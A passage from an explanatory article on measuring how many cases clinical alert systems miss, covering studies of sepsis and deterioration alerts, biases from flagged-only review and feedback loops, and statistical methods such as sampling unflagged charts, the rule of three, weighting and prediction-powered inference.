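Henry and colleagues' study of a sepsis system called TREWS lets us compare the rate at which clinicians confirmed alerts with both sensitivity and PPV. The researchers applied one definition of sepsis to all 469,419 encounters that TREWS screened and found 9,805 cases. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of them, for a sensitivity of 82%, and missed 1,772. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, a rate from which the sensitivity could not have been inferred. The rate was also a poor guide to PPV, since only 25% of all flagged encounters met the researchers' definition, and almost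 half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not meet it.

To see whether the alerts helped, Henry and colleagues compared flagged patients with sepsis by how clinicians had responded. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it. In a similar comparison in 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues found lower mortality among flagged sepsis patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed within three hours.

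Even as a measure of benefit, the comparison is flawed, because a clinician who already suspects sepsis is more likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics quickly. Patients with obvious symptoms therefore tend to end up in the confirmed group, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the record. Even a perfect comparison between the two groups would leave out the 1,772 missed patients, because they had no alert for anyone to confirm.

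The RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey provide a recent example of a reported result that grew as it was repeated. They use the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 variables into a score of how likely a patient is to get worse and updates it every 15 minutes. Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that a score above 60 sends a message to the mobile devices of a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the bedside. The system withholds the message if the patient is already in intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

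The study, published in NEJM AI in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the rollout, mortality in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. Rapid response teams evaluated 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase. In a heading, Pennic writes that the hospitals "Cut In-Hospital Mortality by 18%". The study measured deaths only among patients who had scored above 60, so the comparison excluded deaths among patients who got worse without reaching that score.

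Restricting a before-and-after study to high scorers can also mislead because the group can change. Suppose 1,000 patients at a hospital score above 60, and 231 of them die. Nurses then start recording vital signs more often, which catches brief peaks that put another 200 patients above 60. These patients are less seriously ill, and 10 of them die. Mortality in the high-risk group falls from 23.1% to 20.1% (241 / 1,200), although the same people have died. The RWJBarnabas researchers' risk adjustment partly protects against this. The unadjusted mortality figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, so part of the raw improvement probably came from differences between the patients in the two periods.

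If the benefit is real, as the adjusted figure suggests, it may not come from the score alone. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes it to a combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the response teams. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, says the next phase will look at patients whose scores are rising rapidly. One aim is to reach them before they cross the red threshold, which would help some patients whom the current rule flags late or misses.

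Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a better comparison group in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. They compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals where the system was operating with patients who reached it at hospitals that did not have the system yet. The same score selected both groups, so clinicians' suspicions could not affect which patients were in each. The risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower where the system was operating. The comparison again excluded patients who never reached the threshold.

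A regression discontinuity study includes some unflagged patients because it compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only one triggers alerts, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design with the Epic index in four general medicine units and measured how often care escalated, for example through a transfer to intensive care. But the method estimates the effect of an alert on patients near the threshold. It doesn't count how many patients below the threshold got worse, and it provides the least information about those with very low scores.

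Randomised trials can measure outcomes in all patients, not just those flagged. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial with about 60,000 admissions that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use an early warning system or not. Mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in those without it. Because the trial counted deaths among all the patients in each unit, the results included deaths among patients the system missed. Such a trial gives much stronger evidence that a system does good overall than results from flagged patients alone. It still doesn't estimate sensitivity, since a system that catches a third of deteriorating patients could save many lives even if a better one could save more.

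Researchers have to follow patients with low scores too to find out how many deteriorating patients a score misses. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) did this when they compared the Epic index with five other early warning scores. They included all consecutive adult ward encounters at seven hospitals over more than four years, whatever the patient's score.

### What flagged-only review does well

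Reviewing flagged cases is still useful. It shows how much work the alerts create and how much of that work is wasted, and it lets reviewers judge whether the advice in each alert was safe to follow. In the Boston audit, 92% of alerts matched the structured data, but only 79.7% were clinically valid. Reviewers could discover this gap, about one alert in eight, only by reading the charts of flagged patients.

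The review can also correct an overly favourable summary score. The readmission model in IHI's example had a high area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted higher than a randomly chosen patient who was not. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it can be high even when readmissions are rare and most flagged patients are not readmitted.

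IHI includes sensitivity and negative predictive value as well as PPV in its list of statistical measures to monitor, and asks hospitals to track patients' outcomes and whether clinicians use the tool. At a minimum, it advises hospitals to monitor on a fixed schedule, specify which measures staff must report, and set limits that trigger a formal re-evaluation. If the invented network re-evaluated its system only when PPV fell below 75%, raising the alert threshold would move PPV further above that limit even as the system missed more errors.

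### What regulators and accreditors ask for

Official rules leave hospitals much freedom in this choice. The FDA's regulation on imaging triage software requires the labelling to summarise the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy and its statistical uncertainty. Manufacturers usually report sensitivity and specificity from a set of scans that experts have already classified, so missed cases are counted before the product goes on sale. The regulation does not require each hospital to repeat the test on its own patients, where the case mix and data quality may differ.

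The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but it does not specify sensitivity as one of those metrics. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. Its main elements include ongoing quality monitoring, but the guidance is voluntary.

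None of these three texts requires a hospital to estimate how many cases an alert misses among its own patients. A hospital that wants the estimate has to include it in its monitoring plan or its contract with the vendor, and pay for the chart reviews.

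## How alerts change what the records show

Alerts influence whom clinicians test, whom they treat and what they write down, so the records of flagged and unflagged patients are not comparable. This is a problem when a hospital looks for missed cases by searching its existing data for unflagged patients who have a recorded diagnosis of the problem or who later came to harm from it. A hospital may prefer such a search because it covers every patient and takes less work than reading unflagged charts.

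### Flags lead to tests and diagnoses

Suppose a reviewer in the invented network confirms the alert on the warfarin visit and phones the clinic. The clinic tests how quickly the patient's blood clots, gets a dangerous result, and records a drug interaction. The patient whose visit scored 0.78 has an equally dangerous prescription, but nobody phones, so the clinic doesn't run the test or record an interaction. A search for recorded drug interactions finds only the first patient, so the system appears to have caught every case.

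A randomised trial at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, shows how large this effect can be (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Value of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury in high-risk wards*). Software tracked patients' creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. When creatinine rose sharply, the software randomly either showed doctors an alert or withheld it. Researchers then confirmed kidney injury in 467 patients with a visible alert and 408 without one.

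All 875 patients had kidney injury, but discharge records listed the diagnosis for only 37 of those with a visible alert (7.9%) and 11 of those without one (2.7%). Anyone who counted cases from these records would conclude that 77% of patients with kidney injury had a visible alert, when the true share was 53%.

The effect of alerts on recorded diagnoses varies widely. A meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found that alerts made a recorded diagnosis 28% more likely on average, with very different results from study to study. *Utilizing electronic medical records alert to improve documentation* describes a much larger change at one hospital, which recorded kidney injury in 2 of 29 newborns with high creatinine before it introduced an alert and in all such newborns afterwards. That study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may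 have contributed.

The cases that do get recorded are also unrepresentative. *Identifying acute kidney injury in children* linked laboratory alerts for 6,272 episodes in England to hospital records. Only 19.7% of the episodes had a diagnosis code for kidney injury, and the odds of having one were 8.6 times as high for the most severe episodes as for the mildest. A hospital that searched its codes for missed cases would therefore find mainly the severe ones.

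Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when developers train models on such records. Patients without a test result often count as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write this as a formula:

recorded disease = true disease × tested

The records use 1 for yes and 0 for no, and untested patients always get a 0, even if they are ill. If doctors test one group less often than another that is equally ill, the first group looks healthier. An alert that prompts tests makes unflagged patients look healthier in this way, because doctors test them less often than flagged patients.

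### A reference standard built on the alert

Wu and colleagues also report that their alert had a sensitivity of 99.8%, detecting 875 of 877 cases. That figure is close to circular because, for flagged patients, the researchers started from the creatinine alert itself and ruled out other explanations, such as a kidney transplant or long-standing kidney failure. For the 4,333 unflagged patients, they looked instead for clinical signs such as low urine output, and found two cases.

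The researchers had no independent measure of kidney function. If nobody measured a patient's creatinine at the right time, the patient got no alert, and the researchers could find the injury only if it caused visible signs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these wards did not monitor kidney function adequately. The 99.8% figure mostly shows that the software applied the creatinine rule correctly. The comparison of discharge diagnoses is more reliable, because which doctors saw an alert was random.

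### When only tested patients have an answer

An analyst could exclude untested patients instead of counting them as healthy. The remaining labels would be more accurate, but they would cover only patients who had been selected for testing. This problem, called selective labels, is the machine-learning counterpart of verification bias, and it can make a model rank patients in the wrong order.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) give an example from emergency medicine in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would get a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. All the patients in the training data had undergone cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages.

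The researchers used AUROC, the same area under the curve as in IHI's readmission example, to measure how well the models ranked patients. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, patients with the outcome tend to get lower scores than patients without it.

Among catheterized patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied them to 42,671 patients who had received neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knew the state of these patients' arteries, so the researchers checked for major cardiac events within 30 days. For this group, the models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

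Selection can cause such a reversal when doctors know something the model does not. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have a form of heart disease that does not affect the ECG. Another 200 in the abnormal group have a form that does. Doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG for heart disease. They test patients with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe chest pain, and most patients whose disease does not affect the ECG have such signs.

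| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With disease | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tested | 180 | 810 |
| With disease, among tested | 90 (50%) | 250 (31%) |
| Untested | 820 | 190 |
| With disease, among untested | 10 (1%) | 50 (26%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is true for those patients. Among untested patients, a normal ECG means lower risk, so the model gives its highest scores to the untested patients at lowest risk.

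In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, this reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some disease was undetectable from the model's input. When testing was most selective, the ranking reversed once such disease made up about 35% to 40% of cases.

The results from real patients are harder to interpret because the two AUROC ranges are for different outcomes. A stent is a doctor's decision, and a cardiac event within 30 days can have causes other than a missed blockage. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers trained more models on patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries examined, then evaluated the models on the same untested patients and 30-day events. A model trained to recognise completely or almost completely blocked arteries, which often change the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the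 ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310.

Selection is a plausible cause of the reversals, but probably not the only one. The angina model also scored only 0.402 for 30-day events among catheterized patients, so its ranking was already reversed in the tested group. Unstable angina by definition involves no detectable damage to heart muscle, so a model trained to distinguish it from heart attacks may have learned to recognise the less dangerous condition.

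Analysts often correct for selection by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone left AUROC unchanged at 0.378, while weights that also used the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.638. A hospital can use the second kind of weights only if its records contain doctors' reasons for ordering tests, and often they do not.

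Selection can also make a model seem less accurate than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) describes models built at Stanford to predict the results of three common blood tests. The intended alert is meant to stop doctors from ordering a test when its result is almost certain. If the doctor complies, there is no result to check the prediction against, so the evaluation leaves out the model's easiest cases and keeps only the uncertain ones. In a simulated deployment, the AUROC calculated from the remaining results was up to 20% too low, an error large enough to make a hospital scrap a working model.

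### When a correct alert prevents the outcome

Alerts can also change the record when a hospital counts harm instead of diagnoses. If the warfarin alert leads the clinic to change the antibiotic and this prevents a bleed, the record shows an alert with no bleeding after it, as it would for a false alarm. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this change in the recorded outcome a label inversion.

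In World A, the system flags 800 treatment errors and misses 200. Suppose a quarter of uncorrected errors lead to a hospital admission, so the flagged errors would cause 200 admissions if nobody acted on the alerts. Suppose also that acting on the alerts prevents 150 of those admissions.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions after a flag | 200 | 50 |
| Admissions without a flag | 50 | 50 |
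| Share of flags followed by admission | 20% | 5% |
| Share of admissions that had a flag | 80% | 50% |

The system looks worse as clinics respond more effectively to its alerts. If the clinics prevented all 200 admissions, every admission in the records would be one the system had missed.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Clinicians can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment within five days. These appointments prevent some readmissions, which lowers the observed PPV. The observed negative predictive value is too high because the patients who get no appointment are generally healthier. A team that ignored both effects could raise a false alarm about a sound model or be slow to notice a failing one.

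Evaluators can avoid this problem by judging the model only on patients who got no extra treatment, since their outcomes are unaltered. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) work out when this is valid, using the TREWS sepsis alert as their motivating example. An overall measure such as AUROC will be biased, because most of the untreated patients had low scores. Comparing predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk can still work. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the outcome.

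This method requires that treated and untreated patients with the same score and other recorded factors in the analysis would have fared equally well without treatment. That assumption does not hold if clinicians treat the patients who look sicker in ways the record doesn't capture. The method can still detect a change in the model's performance if the resulting bias stays constant, but clinicians' trust in an alert tends to change with experience. In the simulations, heavy trust in the model delayed detection when its predictions had deteriorated most for high-risk patients, because clinicians treated nearly all of those patients, leaving few untreated ones to monitor.

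Another approach is to ask experts to estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable outcome. It checks predictions against the patient's outcome when that is known and otherwise against the experts' judgments, which it treats as informed guesses.

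### Confirmed flags as training data

These distortions last longer if engineers use the records to train the next version of the system. Suppose the invented network is in World B, where its system finds 800 errors and misses 3,200. The engineers label the 800 confirmed visits as errors and all other visits as error-free. Four out of five real errors now have the wrong label, and training penalises the new version for flagging them.

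The same labels can also lead the network to reject a better system. Suppose a second version finds 500 of the errors the first one missed, and the engineers compare the two on the same year of visits.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Errors already confirmed | 800 | 700 |
| Errors that version 1 missed | 0 | 500 |
| No error | 200 | 100 |
| PPV according to the labels | 80% | 54% |
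| True PPV | 80% | 92% |
| Sensitivity according to the labels | 100% | 88% |
| True sensitivity | 20% | 30% |

Version 2 appears worse than version 1 on both measures, although it is actually better on both. No other model could exceed version 1's sensitivity on these labels, because version 1's alerts determined which visits were checked. Lenders have a similar problem, since a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) analyses this one-sided feedback and concludes that the learner has to obtain labels for some of the cases it would have rejected.

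False alarms can also reinforce themselves. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicted a death and clinicians believed it, the patient received only palliative care and died. That death entered the training data for the next version, where it made the false alarm look like a correct prediction. With repeated updates, the false-alarm rate kept rising. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would not have noticed the rise. The simulated damage was much smaller when clinicians were sceptical of the model.

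Prevented outcomes also contaminate training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths after admission to intensive care, with a threshold set to catch 90% of them. They assumed that acting on the model prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Prevented deaths may not account for the whole fall, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died of neglect. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study reported a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

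One alert can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a kidney-injury model before they trained a model to predict deaths. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed, and the new model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Excluding the patients whose care had changed did not fully restore the models' performance, and a hospital can exclude them only if it records who acted on which alert.

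### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues propose a correction that does not require knowing clinicians' reasons, in which the system withholds some alerts at random. The patients whose alerts are withheld show what happens when nobody responds to an alert. If the system withholds one alert in ten, each of these patients counts ten times in the analysis, to stand in for the nine whose outcomes the alerts may have changed.

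If the network in World A withheld 100 of its 1,000 alerts, it would expect about 20 of those patients to be admitted. Scaled up to all 1,000 alerts, this is 200 admissions that the system would have predicted correctly. Adding the 50 admissions among unflagged patients gives a total of 250, so the network can recover the true sensitivity for admissions, 200 / 250, or 80%. It can also measure the benefit of the alerts by comparing the 20% admission rate after withheld alerts with the 5% rate after visible ones.

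The estimate is imprecise. Chance could easily produce 12 or 28 admissions instead of 20, which would put sensitivity at 71% or 85%. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate even less precise. In simulations by Corbin and colleagues, the weighted estimates were right on average at every withholding rate but varied more as the rate approached zero.

Randomly withholding alerts shows only what happens to flagged patients without an alert. The network's calculation works because hospitals record admissions for all patients, flagged or not. But someone has to read the charts to count treatment errors, and withholding 100 alerts provides no information about errors in the 49,000 unflagged visits.

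It also measures what happens without an alert, which may differ from what happens without treatment, since some clinicians will notice the dangerous prescription themselves. To isolate the effect of treatment, researchers would have to randomise the treatment itself. In a 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues simulated this for follow-up appointments and found that it did not always help. Randomising appointments sped up detection of a decline in the model's performance if the decline affected patients who got an appointment, but slowed detection if it affected those who did not, because randomising left fewer patients without one.

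The main objection to withholding alerts is ethical. In the network's example, withholding 100 alerts would lead to about 15 extra admissions. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that withholding scores must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk. But it also argues that if a hospital has not recorded how staff responded to the scores, withholding them from a group of patients may be the only viable way to update the model. In *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) calculate how large that group should be, since a larger one gives every later patient a better model but leaves more current patients without a score. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept randomisation, because clinicians would lose trust in a system that treated two similar patients differently.

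*A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* describes a study of 1,236 patients at the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah. The researchers randomly assigned half of the patients to a "hold out" group, followed each patient for 60 days, and used the hold-out group to measure the model's accuracy.

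## Sampling the unflagged charts

The reviewers cannot read the charts from all 49,000 unflagged visits in the invented network, but they can read a random sample. A sample of 600 would contain two or three treatment errors in World A, where the system missed 200, and about 39 in World B, where it missed 3,200. The reviewers could therefore tell the two worlds apart with 600 unflagged charts, which they could not do with any number of flagged ones.

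### The procedure

Lawyers already use this method to estimate how many relevant documents a search has left out, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide exact statistics for it. In the network, it would work like this:

1. Fix the version of the system, including its threshold and any instructions to a language model, and choose the period to audit.
2. Write down what counts as a missed error. The definition has to match the one used for flagged charts, because the two counts will be added together.
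3. List every unflagged visit in the period. Visits that the software failed to score because of a fault belong on the list too.
4. Let a computer draw the sample at random.
5. Have the reviewers read the sampled charts, mixed with flagged ones so that they cannot tell which are which.
6. Multiply the share of sampled charts that contain an error by 49,000 to estimate the number of missed errors.
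7. Divide the 800 confirmed errors by the sum of confirmed and missed errors to estimate sensitivity.

The first two steps have to come before anyone reads a chart. If the reviewers found three errors and then decided that two were too minor to count, they would cut the estimate of missed errors by two-thirds. The scaling in step 6 is valid because the charts are drawn at random, unlike the 50 visits that staff reported, which can't validly be scaled.

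### When the sample is clean

If the reviewers find no errors in 600 charts, the system may still have missed some in the 48,400 that nobody has read, but probably not many. If 0.5% of unflagged charts contained an error, the chance of drawing 600 clean charts in a row would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The network can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.5%.

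The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n clean charts. Here the limit is 3/600, which corresponds to at most about 245 missed errors and a sensitivity of at least 800 / 1,045, or 77%. The exact number of clean charts needed for a limit r is log(0.05) / log(1 − r), rounded up. The table applies this formula to the network.

| Clean charts needed | Upper limit on unflagged error rate | Most errors missed | Lowest sensitivity |
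|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 2,450 | 25% |
| 149 | 2% | 980 | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | 490 | 62% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 245 | 77% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 49 | 94% |

Even a fairly good system may not produce a clean sample. In World A, 600 random charts would all be clean only about 9% of the time. One error in the sample would raise the upper limit on missed errors from 245 to about 390, and two would raise it to about 510.

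### When the sample contains errors

If the reviewers instead find errors in three of the 600 charts, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, which implies 245 missed errors and a sensitivity of 77%. These best estimates match the worst plausible case for the clean sample. The 95% interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 50 to about 710. If we take the 800 confirmed errors as fixed, sensitivity is between 53% and 94%.

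The network could also report that 99.5% of its unflagged charts were clean, but we can judge that figure only by comparing the missed errors with those the system caught. Confirmed errors make up 1.6% of all visits and missed errors about 0.5%, so the system catches roughly three errors for each one it misses. If it had flagged only 100 visits and the reviewers had confirmed 80 of them, the same clean rate would mean about 250 missed errors and a sensitivity of 24%.

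### How many charts are enough

The precision of the estimate depends much more on how many missed errors the reviewers find than on how many charts they read. Finding about ten is enough to estimate the network's sensitivity to within roughly ten percentage points in either world. That takes about 150 charts in World B, where missed errors are common, and about 2,400 in World A, where they are rarer. Reviewers therefore need to read far fewer charts to show that a system is poor than to show that it is good.

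Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no method of choosing charts can avoid this much reading. Suppose the network wants to rule out 100 or more missed errors. In the simplest audit, reviewers read about 1,450 random charts and pass the system only if none contains a missed error. If there were 100 errors among the 49,000 charts, a sample of that size would miss all of them at most 5% of the time.

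Their theorem covers every possible audit, including one that chooses each chart in light of what the earlier ones contained and also reads every flagged chart. Let N₀ be the number of unflagged charts and m the number of missed cases to rule out. The audit may wrongly pass a system that missed m or more cases with probability at most δ, and may wrongly fail a system that missed none with probability at most β. When there are no missed cases, such an audit has to read, on average, at least

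(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

unflagged charts. With both probabilities at 5%, that is 0.9 × 490, or 441 charts. A cleverer audit might therefore need fewer than 1,450, but it could not save more than about 70% of the work. It also could not escape the basic proportion, in which halving m doubles the number of charts.

The proof places m errors at random among the N₀ charts. An auditor who reads T charts has at most an mT/N₀ chance of finding one. If they find none, the charts they read look the same as those from a system with no missed errors, so they will pass the system as often as they would pass an error-free one. To keep wrong passes rare, T must be large enough that the auditor usually finds at least one error.

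This kind of audit is hard to pass because a single error in the sample is enough to fail it. A system that had missed only 50 errors would fail the 1,450-chart version more than three-quarters of the time. A network that expects to find some errors should plan to estimate how many there are rather than hope for a sample with none.

### Reading more charts near the threshold

Missed errors are probably more common among visits that scored just below 0.80 than among those near zero. The network can therefore divide the unflagged charts into bands, which statisticians call strata, and sample some bands more heavily than others. In the example below, World A's 200 missed errors are spread unevenly across two bands.

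| | Near the threshold | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged charts | 4,000 | 45,000 |
| Missed errors (unknown to the network) | 160 | 40 |
| Charts reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that a chart is chosen | 7.5% | 0.67% |
| Charts that each reviewed chart stands for | 13.3 | 150 |
| Errors the reviewers expect to find | 12 | 0.27 |

The reviewers can't simply add up the missed errors they find, because they read a much larger share of the charts in the first band. Each error must be weighted by the inverse of its chart's chance of being chosen, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Twelve errors found near the threshold, weighted at 13.3 each, give an estimate of 160 missed errors there.

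The low-score band causes most of the uncertainty. About three times in four, the reviewers will find no errors in it, and the total estimate will be 160 missed errors, for a sensitivity of 83%. About one time in five, they will find a single error, which adds 150 to the estimate, for a total of 310 missed errors and a sensitivity of 72%. The method is right on average, but in this example no single audit is likely to produce the true figures of 200 missed errors and 80% sensitivity.

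Even so, sampling from two bands improves the estimate. Its standard error, a measure of its typical distance from the truth, is about 89 missed errors, compared with 127 for a simple random sample of 600 charts. The network would have to double the simple random sample to match that precision. If the network knew the error rates in advance, the best split would be about 220 charts near the threshold and 380 from the low band. The low band gets more charts, although it contains few errors, because each error found there adds many missed errors to the estimate.

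Stratified samples give weaker guarantees if the largest band gets few charts. If 300 charts from the low-score band contain no missed errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 450 missed errors in that band alone. The bound would be only 245 for the whole list if 600 charts drawn from all of it contained none.

Skipping the low band altogether would be a worse mistake. Every chart needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, or the sample can't support conclusions about charts like it. An audit confined to near-threshold charts would miss errors in charts that score low because they are incomplete.

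### Estimates that depend on one chart

Molina, Fenton and colleagues (2026) used weighted sampling to evaluate an emergency-department alert at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder*. The alert applies fixed rules to diagnosis codes, prescriptions, drug tests and notes, and it flagged 5,701 of 70,880 visits. Physicians read charts from 201 flagged visits and 101 unflagged visits without knowing which were which. They found opioid use disorder in 116 of the flagged charts and one of the unflagged charts.

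Each flagged chart stands for about 28 visits and each unflagged chart for about 645. With these weights, the alert caught an estimated 3,290 cases and missed an estimated 645, for a sensitivity of 84%. Without them, the estimated sensitivity would have been 116 / 117, or 99%.

The 84% estimate depends on a single unflagged chart. It would have been 100% if that patient had not had the disorder, and 72% if the physicians had found one more unflagged patient with the disorder. The published 95% interval, 42% to 97%, reflects this uncertainty.

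The study also estimated a sensitivity of 81% for a language model that read the visit notes, with a much narrower interval of 70% to 88%. But the weighted figures imply that the model recognised the same one patient. If it had missed that patient, its estimated sensitivity would have been about 65%, below the interval.

Bhasin and colleagues offer a free web calculator that applies these weights when reviewers have sampled charts by an algorithm's result. In their simulations, omitting the weights caused larger errors when the disease was rarer. The calculator, as they describe it, does not give confidence intervals, which matter most when reviewers find few missed cases. In their worked example, the interval around the corrected sensitivity of 62% runs from 55% to 68%, which is too narrow for an estimate based on three missed cases. Their interval for negative predictive value corresponds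 to between 21 and 162 missed cases among the 1,000 patients whom the algorithm classed as healthy, which puts sensitivity between 38% and 82%.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) studied how unreliable such corrections are when there are few false negatives. In their first example, 400 people have a normal scan and 40 of them have a biopsy anyway. If five of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 57%. It is 77% if two have cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do.

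They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, in which 10% had the disease and the test's true AUC was 0.750. In each run, about 10% of people had the reference test, mostly those with high screening results, and they applied the Begg and Greenes correction. Five runs on the same data gave corrected AUCs from 0.550, which would make the test look almost useless, to 0.852, which would make it look very good. Over 2,000 runs, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

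More reference tests helped only if they found more false negatives. When 60% of people had the reference test but almost none of them had low screening results, the intervals contained the true value 67% of the time. When 10% had the test but selection for it depended much less on the screening result, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

Published studies show the same contrast. One study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. The estimate was much more stable in a study of heart scans with 32 false negatives. Corrected sensitivity there was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

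In Cronin and Vickers's simulations, the corrected estimates were close to the truth on average, and their main problem was imprecision. Cronin and Vickers call the corrections inadequate, but a hospital can still use them if it draws the unflagged charts at random and publishes an interval that reflects the full uncertainty. If it finds no missed cases, it should report the upper limit from the rule of three rather than a sensitivity of 100%.

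### Letting a language model read every chart

The network could have a language model read all 49,000 unflagged charts and count the errors it finds. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* describes a version of this approach, in which a model judges summaries of patients' records to create a large "silver standard" for estimating PPV and sensitivity without human reviewers. The researchers had to revise the model's instructions because it relied too heavily on recorded diagnoses and often identified disease where there was none. In the network, a model that wrongly marked just 1% of the clean charts would add nearly 490 nonexistent errors to the count, more than twice the true number of missed errors in World A.

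Prediction-powered inference keeps the model's reading of every chart but uses a random sample read by people to correct it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for estimating a rate:

estimated rate = average model answer on all charts + average of (human answer − model answer) on the sample

The model and the reviewers each answer 1 if they judge that a chart contains an error and 0 if not. Suppose the model marks 240 of the 49,000 charts. The reviewers read 600 random charts and disagree with the model about only one, which the model marked but they judge clean. The correction is −1/600, or −82 charts when scaled to all 49,000, so the estimate is 240 − 82 = 158 missed errors. If the one disagreement had been an error that the model overlooked, the correction would have been +82 and the estimate 322.

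The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the model is poor, but a poor model can make the estimate less precise than one from the human sample alone. According to Song and colleagues, when people have read only a small share of the charts, the method improves precision if the variance of the model's answers is less than twice their covariance with the human answers. For a rare yes-or-no problem such as a missed error, this means that more than half of the charts the model marks must contain an error.

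In World A, a model might mark 240 charts and catch 160 of the 200 missed errors. Combining its marks with 600 human reviews would give about the same precision as 1,000 human reviews alone. A less accurate model that marked 1,000 charts to catch 150 errors would roughly double the standard error, from 127 missed errors to about 270. A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this increase by giving the model's marks less weight when they are less informative.

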